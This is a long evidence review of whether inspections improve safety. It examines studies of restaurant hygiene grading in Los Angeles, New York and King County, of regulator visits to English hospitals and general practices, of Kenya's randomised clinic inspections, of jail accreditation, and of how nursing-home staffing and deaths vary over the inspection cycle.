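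We can learn little from these trials about what would happen if inspections stopped. The first visit of the year may provide most of the benefit and the fourth very little. Hamilton's records fit that pattern. In 2001, inspectors made 71 percent of the required visits, and 43 percent of routine inspections needed no follow-up. By 2003, the figures were 85 and 77 percent. Inspectors made 95 percent of required visits by 2005, but compliance did not improve further. Other changes in those years could also explain these results. Newbold and colleagues also cite older studies suggesting that one inspection a year is too few to keep kitchens clean.

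The Hamilton trial also hardly changed how often restaurant operators expected to be inspected, because officials did not tell them about the extra visits and most did not notice them. Operators who expected more inspections might have behaved differently. Among inspectors who answered a survey, the share who thought that more routine inspections would reduce the need for return visits fell from 76 percent before the trial to 37 percent afterwards.

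### Do inspection scores predict outbreaks?

A hygiene grade can guide diners only if it reflects their risk of falling ill. Tennessee's inspectors score restaurants out of 100 on 44 items, 13 of them critical. Jones and colleagues found that 49 restaurants with outbreaks had averaged 81.2 at their last routine inspection beforehand, compared with 82.2 for all routine inspections from 1993 to 2000. The scores therefore did little to predict outbreaks.

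Part of the problem is that the score counts violations that are not critical. These include all twelve of the violations that inspectors cited most often, several of which concerned dirty or damaged floors, walls and equipment that does not touch food. Inspectors found at least one critical violation in 44 percent of inspections that scored above 80, but none in 1,698 inspections that scored between 60 and 80. Scores also varied with the inspector.

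Individual violations may be more informative than the total score. Inspectors had cited the outbreak restaurants more often than others for poor handwashing and hygiene, and for unsafe storage of toxic products, but 49 restaurants are too few to be sure. Jones and colleagues describe earlier research as contradictory. Irwin and colleagues concluded in 1989 that routine inspections in Seattle and King County could predict outbreaks, whereas Penman and colleagues reported in 1996 that inspections in Alabama and Mississippi had not predicted them. *Temporal Screening of High-Risk Food Service Inspections in New York State, 2023–2025*, a 2026 paper on using machine learning to identify high-risk inspections, reviews the evidence and also concludes that scores alone do not correspond closely to outbreaks.

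Scores could be poor predictors of outbreaks even if inspections worked well. If an inspector finds spoiled chicken and the cook throws it away, the restaurant gets a low score but nobody falls ill. The better inspectors are at getting hazards fixed, the less accurately their scores will predict outbreaks. Tennessee restaurants that scored below 60 gained an average of 16 points by the next routine inspection, although some of that gain was probably regression to the mean. But because the link between scores and outbreaks is weak, a rise in a city's average score is poor evidence that fewer people are getting ill.

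### The Los Angeles grade cards

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display a card showing the grade from their latest inspection, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Each of the 88 cities in the county could decide whether to require the cards. By the end of 1998, about 80 percent of the restaurants studied were in places that required them.

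Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimated that hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. Once restaurants had cards, an A brought in about 5 percent more revenue than a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions. They estimated that the cards reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

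Many officials found this persuasive. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades. Supporters cited the illness finding in 61 percent of the adoption debates identified in the paper.

### A salmonella outbreak before the grades

Jin and Leslie used hospital data for 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the series to 1983 to 2009 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories must report to the authorities. The longer records show that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history hit southern California just before Los Angeles introduced its grades. Much of the contamination appears to have come from a single egg ranch. Egg producers responded with salmonella testing, vaccination and stricter safety rules, and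 infections fell for several years. Infections in northern California had not risen overall during the outbreak, so they did not fall comparably afterwards.

Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades. The table shows reported salmonella infections per 100,000 people in both counties.

| Year | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
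| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

In 1998, the rate fell 20 percent in Los Angeles and 41 percent in Orange County. Comparing Los Angeles with all of California hides Orange County's larger drop, because the northern counties make the state's average trend flatter.

Ho and colleagues ran a placebo test. They applied Jin and Leslie's method to the other Southern California counties as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, though none had changed its grading policy. Using the original years, the method gave Los Angeles a fall of about 27 percent where display was compulsory and 24 percent where it was voluntary. The corresponding figures for the other counties were 24 and 27 percent. The method therefore produced about the same fall where there were no new grades to cause it.

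### The missing interaction term

Ho and colleagues also found a flaw in the regression itself. Jin and Leslie had two comparisons to draw on. They could compare Los Angeles with other places, and foodborne illness with digestive disorders that restaurant hygiene should not affect, such as ulcers. A full "triple difference" uses both:

**effect = (change in F in LA − change in F elsewhere) − (change in D in LA − change in D elsewhere)**

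Here F is the logarithm of hospital admissions for foodborne illness and D is the logarithm of admissions for other digestive disorders. A small change in a logarithm is roughly a percentage change, so −0.05 means a fall of about 5 percent.

Jin and Leslie's regression let the two kinds of illness follow different trends in Los Angeles, but forced them to share one trend everywhere else. In reality, foodborne admissions were falling and other digestive admissions were rising. The consequences are clearest when the rest of Southern California serves as the comparison. Between the periods before and after grading, F fell by 0.19 in both places, while D rose by 0.08 in Los Angeles and 0.09 elsewhere. The full formula gives

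**(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01**

or 0.02 before rounding, which is essentially no effect. The original regression replaces both trends outside Los Angeles with an average of −0.05. Its fitted changes for Los Angeles are −0.20 and 0.09, so the calculation becomes

**(−0.20 + 0.05) − (0.09 + 0.05) = −0.29**

or −0.28 before rounding, an apparent fall of about 24 percent. The missing piece is an interaction term that allows foodborne illness to have its own trend outside Los Angeles.

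Adding the term removes only part of the effect when the comparison is the rest of California, as in the original study. The estimated fall shrinks from about 27 to 18 percent for compulsory display, and from 24 to 14 percent for voluntary display. The effect disappeared only when Ho and colleagues also accounted for the outbreak, either by using Southern California as the comparison or by adding campylobacter, a common foodborne infection that Jin and Leslie had left out. With campylobacter included, both estimates shrink to about 10 percent and are no longer statistically significant.

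### What each side leaves standing

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, stand by their finding that admissions fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They agree that the fall was not significantly different from that in the rest of Southern California, which they suggest may be because the grades also improved hygiene in neighbouring counties. If so, comparing Los Angeles with those counties would hide a real benefit.

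In their 2019 rejoinder, *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho quote Jin and Leslie as accepting that results with the interaction term are "more trustworthy". Jin and Leslie also acknowledge that media attention, political pressure and food safety education could have affected the results. The main remaining disagreement is about why illness fell across the whole region.

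The timing fits the outbreak better than the grades. Infections were already falling before 1998, so the grades could not have started the decline. The apparent effect also shows up across Southern California in the first quarter of 1998, when most Los Angeles restaurants had not yet had a graded inspection, according to Jin and Leslie's original data. Owners may have cleaned up in anticipation, but it is hard to see why restaurants in San Diego, 120 miles away, would have responded just as quickly and strongly. Such spillovers would also undermine the original study, which relied on differences between Los Angeles and nearby areas.

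Handan-Nader and Ho also added data for 1993 and 1994 to Jin and Leslie's new tests. With the outbreak's peak included, Los Angeles and Northern California had clearly different trends before the grades were introduced, so the north is not a suitable control. The evidence against using the rest of the state as a whole is weaker and depends on the test used. Even with the missing term and the extra years included, admissions fell about 22 percent more in Los Angeles than in the north where display was compulsory. But the end of an outbreak confined to the south would produce a similar gap even if the grades had no effect.

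Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so those still stand. They also did not show that the grades had no effect on health. In their corrected comparison with Southern California, the estimate for compulsory display is zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. Grades could have prevented a worthwhile number of illnesses without a detectable effect in these data.

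The original claim still appears in CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, an undated guide for local policymakers, which says that Los Angeles's programme was associated with a 13.1 percent fall in hospital admissions. That figure comes from a 2005 version of the research, in which Ho and colleagues found the same problems.

### New York's letter grades

New York City introduced letter grades in 2010. Within two years, the mayor and health officials were linking them to a 13.5 percent fall in salmonella infections, according to the Associated Press story *NYC* (2012).

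*Restaurant Inspection Letter Grades and Salmonella Infections* (Firestone and Hedberg, 2018) covers a longer period. The city averaged 15.8 *Salmonella* infections per 100,000 people a year in 2006–2010 and 12.6 in 2011–2015, while the average in the rest of the state fell only from 12.9 to 12.0. After adjusting for earlier trends, the paper estimates that the city's rate fell 5.3 percent a year relative to the rest of the state once the grades were in place.

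As in Los Angeles, however, neighbouring areas that the programme did not cover also improved. In a separate analysis, infections after 2010 fell by 8.8 percent a year in the city and 7.5 percent a year in the surrounding counties. Firestone and Hedberg point out that many people from outside the city eat there, including about 550,000 commuters to Manhattan, and may have benefited from cleaner restaurants. This is more plausible than a spillover from Los Angeles to San Diego. But spillovers could explain most of the suburban fall only if people in the suburbs caught nearly as large a share of their infections in city restaurants as city residents do. A change in the region's food supply would be a simpler explanation.

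Even if the programme did reduce illness, the letter grades may not have been the cause. The city also changed how often it inspected restaurants, increased the risk of fines and offered more training. Better detection of salmonella in the years before the grades could also have affected the earlier trend.

The evidence that inspection results improved is stronger. Firestone and Hedberg cite research in which 35 percent more restaurants earned A grades in the three years after grading began than in the three years before. After 18 months, 81 percent of adults in the city had seen the grades, and 88 percent of those took them into account when choosing where to eat. This gives owners a strong reason to seek an A, but they can get one by having a more lenient inspector as well as by keeping a cleaner kitchen.

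### Seattle's randomised trial

Ho and colleagues discovered the problems with the Los Angeles study while planning a trial of restaurant ratings in Seattle and the rest of King County. They had intended to look for a 20 percent fall in hospital admissions. *Feasible Policy Evaluation by Design* (Handan-Nader, Ho and Elias, 2020) explains why that would not work.

Investigators can rarely tell which restaurant made someone ill. Of 3,280 complaints to the health department from 2011 to 2016, laboratory tests linked only 21 to a restaurant in the county, and investigators considered a link probable in another 69. The researchers therefore had to compare whole areas instead of assigning individual restaurants to receive ratings and counting their sick customers.

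Hospital admissions across an area are too few and too erratic to show whether hygiene grades prevent illness. Between 2013 and 2015, the county's rate rose by 60 percent amid outbreaks linked to the restaurant chain Chipotle and a large meat producer. A 20 percent effect would be hard to see against swings of that size. Ho and colleagues calculate that a single outbreak in 2014, linked to the poultry company Foster Farms, could account for nearly 20 percent of foodborne hospital admissions in a year across all of California.

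The researchers switched to seven infections that laboratories and doctors must report, which gave them about 8.5 times as many cases. The county wanted ratings everywhere by the end of 2017, so no area could go without them permanently. The researchers divided much of the county into four regions and introduced ratings in one region each quarter, in random order. In this "stepped-wedge" design, regions still waiting for ratings serve as controls for those that have them. Comparing regions within the same quarter removes the effect of a countywide outbreak, and comparing each region with its own past removes lasting differences between regions.

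With only four regions, a conventional statistical test would have found a non-existent effect 25 percent of the time. The researchers reduced this to 4 percent by comparing the actual result with those from all 120 possible outcomes of the draw. They also used an algorithm to create regions with similar histories of illness, which raised their chance of detecting a 20 percent fall from 33 percent with the county's existing districts to 85 percent.

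Reported illnesses in King County did not fall. The estimate was a 14 percent rise, which could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval excludes a fall of more than about 7 percent. Hospital admissions did not change significantly either. This is good evidence against a large, immediate effect like the one claimed for Los Angeles, though a smaller or slower benefit remains possible. The illness data ended in early 2018 and recorded where patients lived, not where they had eaten. The county's ratings ran from "needs to improve" to "excellent" and were based on several inspections, so the result may not apply to letter grades elsewhere.

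The trial also checked kitchens more directly. For 18 months, contractors trained in part by the Food and Drug Administration visited randomly chosen restaurants and recorded risky practices, without giving grades or sending reports to the owners. They found 3 percent more violations in regions with ratings than in regions still waiting for them, and 5 percent fewer in restaurants that had already had a graded inspection. Neither difference was statistically significant. Over the same period, the county's own inspectors cited far fewer of the serious violations that counted towards ratings, but about as many of the minor ones that did not. Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the ratings probably made inspectors more reluctant to cite serious violations. Without the contractors' visits, the county might have taken the fall in citations as proof that kitchens had become safer.

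Ratings may also have helped officials find outbreaks. The county recorded more confirmed or probable outbreaks after ratings began, perhaps because the new signs carried a code linking to instructions for reporting food poisoning. But most of the increase came from the first region, where shellfish had caused several outbreaks of norovirus (a stomach infection).

The financial benefit was modest even on the most favourable reading of the illness data. Handan-Nader and colleagues estimate that preventing 7 percent of the county's salmonella and campylobacter infections would be worth about $220,000 a year. The county's food programme had an $11 million budget and, by one estimate, spent 5 to 20 percent of its effort on the ratings during two years of preparation.

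## Do inspections make care homes and hospitals safer?

The clearest evidence that inspections improve health care comes from a randomised trial in Kenya of clinics that inspectors had rarely visited. The inspected clinics bought better equipment and improved their buildings, but the researchers detected no improvement in how safely staff treated patients. In England, where inspectors routinely visit hospitals and general practices, researchers found no overall improvement in patient falls, pressure ulcers or prescribing after a visit. Evidence from American nursing homes is weaker and inconsistent.

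Good studies were scarce until recently. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, looked for research on whether outside inspection improves care. It found only two studies, and the effect is unclear, according to its summary of the review. One was a randomised trial in 20 South African public hospitals, according to *A systematic review of hospital accreditation*. The other tracked MRSA, an infection that resists common antibiotics, in British hospitals during a programme of infection inspections. SUPPORT Summaries' *Do external inspections of compliance with standards improve quality of care* (2016) describes the effects on compliance, quality of care and MRSA as uncertain.

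### English hospitals before and after a visit

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health and social care in England. It can warn providers, change the conditions of their registration and prosecute them. It used to send two to five inspectors to a hospital for two or three days to check it against 28 standards. In 2013 it began sending larger teams for longer visits and rating each hospital on a four-step scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding".

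*The effect of external inspections on safety in acute hospitals* (Castro-Avila, Bloor and Thompson, 2019) used the changeover to compare 150 acute trusts, the public bodies that run England's general hospitals. In the year from September 2013, the CQC inspected 66 of them the new way and 46 the old way, and did not inspect the other 38. The study tracked pressure ulcers and falls that injured a patient, which both depend on the quality of nursing. Hospital staff counted them on one day each month. The table shows how much each rate was changing per month, in cases per 10,000 patients.

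| Type of inspection | Pressure ulcers, before | Pressure ulcers, after | Harmful falls, before | Harmful falls, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | −4.8 | −1.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Old | −7.0 | −0.5 | −8.0 | −0.5 |
| None (split at November 2013) | −7.7 | −2.4 | −2.5 | −0.6 |

Both kinds of harm were becoming rarer before the inspections, and the improvement slowed afterwards. Castro-Avila and colleagues suggest that preparing for an inspection may have taken managers and nurses away from patients. But progress also slowed in the uninspected hospitals, so the inspections probably did not cause the slowdown. The rates may have become harder to reduce once they were low.

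The study is a weak test of whether hospitals need inspectors. Half of the "uninspected" trusts had an inspection within about five months of the study period, so the study mostly compares hospitals inspected now with hospitals inspected a little earlier or later. If the prospect of a visit keeps every hospital safer, the study would miss that benefit. Better reporting after an inspection could also hide an improvement, as it could with workplace injuries. Castro-Avila and colleagues cite research suggesting that routine systems record only about 56 percent of falls and 23 percent of pressure ulcers.

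A conference abstract, *Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspections reduce adverse events on acute hospitals*, reports a more favourable result for hospitals that were performing poorly. It covers the same two harms over the same years, but separates the 47 trusts whose rates had been flat or rising from the 96 whose rates had been falling. However, regression to the mean could produce this result even if the inspections had no effect.

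### General practices and their prescribing

The CQC began inspecting and rating all of England's general practices in 2014. *Association between regulator inspection and ratings on primary care prescribing* (Allen, Walshe and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,771 practices from 2013 to 2019. The first inspections were spread over several years, so practices still waiting for theirs could serve as controls.

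The study used four measures of prescribing that the CQC itself monitored:

- how many antibiotics a practice prescribed
- what share of them were broad-spectrum drugs, which doctors should hold back for when narrower ones will not work
- how many sleeping pills and similar drugs it prescribed
- what share of its anti-inflammatory painkillers were ibuprofen or naproxen, which carry lower risks than the alternatives

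None of the four measures changed significantly in the six months after an inspection. For the painkiller measure, the estimate was a fall of 0.03 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.13. This narrow interval rules out all but a very small average effect.

The average combines improvements at some practices with declines at others. Before inspections began, the share of safer painkillers was 3.4 points lower at practices later rated "inadequate" than at those later rated "good". More than six months after inspection, the share had risen by 1.3 points at the inadequate practices and fallen by 0.3 points at the good ones, which closed nearly half of the gap. Prescribing of broad-spectrum antibiotics also improved at inadequate practices and worsened at good and outstanding ones.

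Allen and colleagues attribute some of this narrowing to the inspections and ratings. Poorly rated practices may have worked to improve, while well-rated ones may have become complacent. But regression to the mean would also narrow the gap, especially if inspectors gave low ratings partly because a practice's recent prescribing looked bad. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and either way, patients received no better prescriptions on average.

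### Could the CQC tell which hospitals were unsafe?

Inspections do the most good where care is worst, so the CQC tried to identify the worst hospitals in advance. It combined about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times and staff surveys, into a risk score for each trust. *Intelligent Monitoring* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections.

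The risk scores did not predict the inspectors' ratings. Dividing trusts into high and low risk matched the inspectors' verdict 48 percent of the time. Inspectors rated 82 of the 103 trusts "requires improvement" or "inadequate", so calling every trust poor would have been right 80 percent of the time. The highest risk band contained only 6 of the 13 inadequate trusts.

The indicators may have been poor measures of care, or the inspectors may have been judging something that the indicators left out. Griffiths and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no third measure of quality. Either way, the CQC could not have used these scores to send inspectors where they would prevent the most harm, as OSHA might do with injury records.

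### Nursing homes in the path of a hurricane

American nursing homes undergo a separate inspection for fire safety and, since 2016, for emergency planning. *Federal inspection timing, not compliance, associated with nursing home post-disaster outcomes* (Festa, Alexovitz and colleagues, 2025) examined whether these inspections protected residents when Hurricane Ian struck in September 2022. The storm hit 920 homes with 56,825 elderly residents. Of these homes, 209 had gone longer than the recommended maximum of 16 months without an inspection.

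Residents of homes with overdue inspections were 12 percent more likely to be hospitalized in the weeks after the storm (confidence interval 1 to 24 percent), but no more likely to die. Among homes with up-to-date inspections, residents of those that had broken at least one rule were no more likely to be hospitalized or to die than residents of the rest.

Festa and colleagues suggest that the visit itself helps more than the verdict. Staff who expect an inspector may stay prepared, and an experienced inspector may offer useful advice that no rule requires. Both explanations are plausible, but the study is weak evidence for them. Only one of its four comparisons was statistically significant, and by a small margin. If inspections had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be almost a one-in-five chance of at least one significant result. Deaths, the study's main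 outcome, did not differ.

Inspections also do not fall overdue at random. An area whose inspection agency is short of staff may also be short of nurses and doctors, so its nursing homes might send more residents to hospital whether or not their inspections are overdue. The researchers weighted the data to balance the characteristics of residents, homes and areas, but they could balance only what they had measured. Two other 2025 studies test the effect of timing more directly by following nursing homes through the inspection cycle.

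The study also does not show that compliance is useless. Inspectors rated nearly all violations of these rules at similar, low levels of seriousness, so a home with one trivial fault counted the same as one with a dangerous gap in its plans. Some homes may also have fixed their faults before the storm, and, as with restaurant scores, a violation fixed after an inspection will not predict later harm.

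### Safer for nurses, worse for residents?

An inspection can reduce one harm and increase another. Nurses and care assistants often injure themselves lifting residents, and OSHA targeted nursing homes along with other dangerous workplaces. Li (2017), in *Helping Nurses or Hurting Patients*, used OSHA's injury-rate cutoff to estimate the effect of inspections on nursing homes. According to the paper's 2018 conference version, crossing the cutoff raised the chance of an inspection by 32 percentage points.

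A year after an inspection, cases that led to time off, restricted duties or a transfer had fallen by 5.6 per 100 employees, or 38 percent. But health inspectors were 17 percentage points more likely to cite the homes over help with daily activities such as washing and eating, and residents showed more behavioural problems. Li attributes this to staff moving residents less often to protect their own backs.

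The share of residents recorded as fully dependent on staff fell by 4.2 percentage points for getting in and out of bed or a chair, 6.9 for using the toilet and 3.6 for eating. Li takes this to mean that staff were giving less help, but on its own it could also mean that residents had become more independent. The rise in citations supports Li's interpretation.

The study is known only from conference papers, and its main result is hard to reconcile with Li and Singleton's published work on the same programme. They estimated a small rise in injuries across health services as a whole, which could easily be due to chance. The trade-off is therefore plausible but not established. OSHA's own data would not show it, because the agency collects injury figures for staff but not for residents.

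### Kenya's randomised inspections

Before 2016, inspectors reached about 4 percent of Kenyan health facilities a year, usually after a complaint or a serious accident. The government then introduced a checklist of 471 items for public and private facilities, with fixed consequences for each range of scores:

| Score, as a percentage of the maximum | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Below 10, or no valid licence | Immediate closure |
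| 11–40 | Three months to improve, then another inspection |
| 41–60 | Six months to improve, then another inspection |
| 61–75 | Another inspection after 12 months |
| Above 75 | Another inspection after 24 months |

A facility in either of the middle bands that require improvement was supposed to close if it did not reach a higher band by its third inspection. The government provided no money for repairs.

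In *Randomized Regulation* (2023), Bedoya, Das and Dolinger tested the system in three counties with 1,348 facilities. They grouped neighbouring facilities into 273 local markets and randomly assigned 186 to inspections and 87 to a control group. Assigning whole markets let them count the effects of closures, new clinics and patients moving between facilities. A separate research team scored the facilities three to eight months after the programme ended, so the results did not depend on the inspectors' own reports.

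Facilities in the inspected markets scored 5.2 points higher than the controls, which averaged 35.5 out of 100. Private facilities gained 6.3 points and public ones 2.8. Closures contributed little to this improvement. The government shut 24 percent of private facilities in the inspected markets at some point, but many reopened, often still without a licence. Improvement within existing facilities accounted for 87 percent of the gain in the average patient's care, as measured by the checklist, while poor facilities leaving the market accounted for 5 percent.

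The clinics improved their equipment and infrastructure more than their paperwork. Compliance rose by 7.2 points for equipment and 6.3 points for infrastructure, but by only 3.5 points for written procedures. They could have added 34 points to their scores by meeting only the cheapest requirements, such as printing instructions and putting them on the wall, which would have taken the average facility past the threshold of 60. Patients did not pay more on average, and poorer people did not use the facilities less.

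It is less clear that patients became safer. The researchers watched staff in 19,178 clinical interactions and found no significant change in how well staff followed infection-control practices. Staff had plenty of room to improve, since they had met hand hygiene rules only 2 percent of the time before the trial. The researchers had no data on infections or deaths. If a life is assigned a low monetary value, the programme would need to prevent about nine deaths in 8 million visits to justify its cost. Bedoya and colleagues calculate that a trial would need more than a billion patients in each group to detect an effect that small.

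### What did Kenya have that the weaker cases lacked?

The two studies differed most in how much the chance of inspection changed. Most Kenyan facilities went from almost no chance of a visit to near certainty, whereas English hospitals were already inspected regularly. The Kenyan trial therefore measures what happens when a government starts inspecting, while the English hospital study measures little more than the effect of when an inspection happens. Kenyan facilities also had more to fix, since 97 percent scored 60 or less at the start.

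The prospect of an inspection matters even when everyone can read the rules. For *Publication of inspection frameworks*, Weenink, Wallenburg and colleagues (2020) interviewed 39 people in Dutch health care about the national inspectorate's published standards. Nursing-home managers expected a visit and prepared for it. Many dentists thought a visit unlikely because the country has thousands of practices, and they gave the standards little attention. In Kenya, control facilities also received the checklist, but their scores did not change.

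Kenya also attached a deadline and a consequence to a poor score. The CQC has strong powers, but Castro-Avila and colleagues point out that when it asks for improvements without formal enforcement, hospitals may not know what to do or by when. In the American emergency inspections, inspectors graded nearly all faults the same, so serious and minor ones drew much the same response. The two studies in the Cochrane review combined inspection with extra support and did not test sanctions.

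A comparison with the SafeCare programme also suggests that sanctions matter. SafeCare gave clinics mentoring and supervision to help them meet safety standards. It had no effect after a year in Nigeria and raised scores in Tanzania by 8.5 percent at a cost of more than $8,000 per clinic. Similar private clinics in the Kenyan trial improved by 23 percent at a cost of about $500 each. But the countries and clinics differed in other ways, and nobody has randomly assigned Kenyan clinics to inspections with and without sanctions.

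The threat of closure cannot fully explain the improvement, because enforcement was much weaker than the rules required. Because of delays, only 6 percent of facilities received all three inspections, and closures took an average of 70 days instead of one. Most closures were for missing licences, not for failure to improve. The private clinics least likely to face closure improved by 7.6 points and those most likely to face it improved by 5.5, though this difference could be due to chance. Bedoya and colleagues suggest that good clinics invested to stay ahead of improving competitors. They also accept that clinics may have overestimated the risk of closure, or that inspectors' in-person advice may have helped.

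Publicizing the results did not raise scores further. In 96 of the inspected markets, inspectors also posted a letter grade from A to D in each facility, and staff handed out 65,000 leaflets. Scores rose by 4.9 points in those markets and by 5.4 points where the results stayed private. Few patients noticed the grades, so the trial provides little evidence about what would happen if more did.

The quality of the inspectors may be the hardest part to copy. The programme chose the best 12 candidates from a training course, gave them tablets with a standard protocol, and checked some of their work. Facilities made very few complaints about corruption. A national programme would need many more inspectors and could not be so selective.

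### Fewer deaths without penalties

A trial in American jails suggests that an outside check can save lives even when failure carries no penalty. The trial tested health care accreditation, in which an outside body approves the provider itself. The National Commission on Correctional Health Care, a private non-profit organisation, sets standards for medical care in jails, trains staff and audits compliance. In *The Hidden Health Care Crisis Behind Bars*, Alsan and Yang (2025) randomly offered 22 of 44 jails a large subsidy to start accreditation immediately, while the other 22 had to wait about two years.

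In the six months after the auditors' expected visits, 27 people died in the control jails and 5 in the jails offered early accreditation. The researchers estimate that completing the accreditation process cut deaths by 71 percent. They found a similar effect when they counted only deaths reported in the news, so the jails are unlikely to have produced the result by concealing deaths. Deaths also did not appear to have shifted to the period after release.

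Deaths probably fell because the jails screened new arrivals better. Medical staff checked more often for drug withdrawal and suicidal thoughts, and reported better cooperation with guards. The fall was concentrated in the first seven days after admission, when the dangers of withdrawal and suicide are greatest. The jails did not hire more staff, and treatment for the conditions found in screening did not measurably improve.

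A 71 percent fall is surprisingly large, given that compliance with quality standards, weighted by how important experts considered them, improved by only 13 percent. There were only 32 deaths in total, so the true effect could be considerably smaller. The auditors found that the accredited and applicant jails met 74 percent of essential standards on average, while the researchers found 58 percent, so the auditors' own scores would not have resolved the question.

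The timing suggests that the standards and training caused much of the fall in deaths. Deaths began to fall in the first three months after Alsan and Yang assigned jails to the programme, when the jails received the standards. The auditors were not due until about six months later. Staff may have acted on the standards partly because an audit was coming, but the trial could not test this because no group received the standards without an audit to follow.

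## Does good behaviour last between visits?

In American nursing homes, much of the good behaviour does not last between inspections. Staffing drops after an inspection and rises again as the next one approaches, and residents are slightly more likely to die in between. Researchers can see this cycle because nursing homes report daily staffing and the government records when residents die. The OSHA studies, which differ on whether an inspection's benefit lasts one year or several, counted injuries by the year and could not have detected such a cycle.

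### When the next visit cannot come yet

A manager who can change behaviour from week to week cares less about the yearly chance of a visit than about the inspection hazard, or the chance of one this week. The deterrence condition then becomes

**cost of complying this week < inspection hazard this week × chance of detection × penalty**

The machine guard in the earlier example costs about $10 a week to keep, and a visit costs a factory without one $3,200 on average. Suppose inspectors come about once a year. If they are equally likely to come in any week, the chance of a visit each week is about 1 in 52 and the expected penalty is $62 a week, so the manager keeps the guard on. If they never return within 35 weeks of a visit, the manager takes the guard off for those weeks, saves $350 and risks no penalty. Once the weekly chance of a visit reaches 5 percent, the expected penalty is $160 a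 week and the manager puts the guard back on. The fine and the number of inspections are the same in both cases, but in the second the workers go unprotected for eight months.

Fixing problems just before an inspection only works for those a manager can fix quickly. A manager can refit a machine guard in minutes, but a neglected building or an untrained workforce will still look bad when the inspector arrives.

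Nursing homes face a hazard much like the one in the second case. Federal law requires state agencies to inspect each home without notice at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. But 74 percent of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, calculate that the hazard stays near zero until about week 35 and then rises steeply. A complaint can bring an inspector at any time, but staff at a home that has just had its routine inspection know that the next routine one is months away. Gandhi and colleagues found that the time since the last inspection also predicted the timing of the next one well for New York restaurants, mines, public housing and makers of drugs, food and tobacco products.

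### Staffing and deaths over the inspection cycle

Gandhi and colleagues used an index of effort to measure how homes respond. Most of its measures are staffing hours from 2017–2019 payroll records, such as registered nurses' hours and weekend hours. The index also includes the share of residents whom staff do not physically restrain or give antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to keep residents quiet. The researchers compared each home with itself at different points in the inspection cycle, after removing changes that affected all homes in the same calendar week.

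Effort jumps during the inspection and then declines over about 20 weeks, the period when inspectors may still return to check that the home has fixed its faults. Staffing drops as soon as the last of these return visits is over. Effort is flat in the middle of the cycle and climbs again as the next inspection becomes more likely. Residents' chance of surviving the next four weeks follows the same U-shape. When effort was one standard deviation higher, deaths were 5.4 percent lower. But outside the week of the inspection, effort varied by only about 0.15 standard deviations over the cycle, which implies a swing in deaths of less than 1 percent. That is too small to notice in any one home, but it adds up across an industry with more than a million residents.

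Several checks suggest that the hazard causes the cycle. Homes raised their effort sooner in states with shorter cycles, and for-profit homes responded more than non-profit ones. Survival varied mainly among people in the first 90 days of their stay, who are more likely to die than long-term residents. Predicted survival, based on residents' age, diagnoses and other facts known at admission, did not change over the cycle, so healthier admissions are unlikely to explain why homes looked safer before an inspection. The pattern was similar when the researchers followed residents for a year, so the extra effort did not merely delay deaths by a few weeks.

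The homes do not seem to have been tipped off about the date, because staffing rose only on the first day of the inspection and not in the days before it. Homes that inspectors visited earlier in the cycle also did slightly worse, as one would expect if the visit caught them unprepared.

### Would random timing save lives?

No regulator has tested random timing in a trial, so Gandhi and colleagues built a model of a home that chooses its effort each week. Extra effort costs progressively more, and sudden changes are especially expensive because the home has to hire staff or lay them off. In return, the home can expect fewer citations if inspectors come. The number of citations depends on a running average of effort:

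**effort that counts now = 0.75 × this week's effort + 0.25 × effort that counted last week**

Effort made a month ago has almost no weight in this average, so a home does best to save its effort for the weeks when an inspection is likely. The researchers chose the costs that best reproduced the real cycle, then ran the model under other inspection schedules. The table compares each schedule with having no inspections. "Information" is how much the regulator knows about a home's quality in an average week, with 100 percent being perfect knowledge.

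| Schedule | Lives saved per year | Lives saved per 1,000 inspections | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current number and timing | 886 | 57 | 56.3% |
| Current number, random timing | 978 | 63 | 54.8% |
| Current number, fixed dates | 771 | 50 | 56.3% |
| 25% more, current timing | 1,112 | 57 | 58.9% |
| 25% more, random timing | 1,225 | 63 | 56.8% |

Timing inspections randomly saves 92 more lives a year than the current schedule, the same number that 10 percent more inspections would save. This is because effort increases more when the weekly chance of an inspection rises from zero to 2 percent than when it rises from 8 to 10 percent, so a small constant chance produces more effort over the year than a large chance at the end of the cycle.

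Inspecting 25 percent more often would save 226 lives with the current timing, but some state agencies already struggle to inspect as often as the law requires. Gandhi and colleagues also write that extra inspections are 50 percent more effective when their timing is random. That figure appears to include the gain from random timing. Based on the numbers in the table, 25 percent more inspections save about 247 lives when timing is random, which is only 9 percent more than 226.

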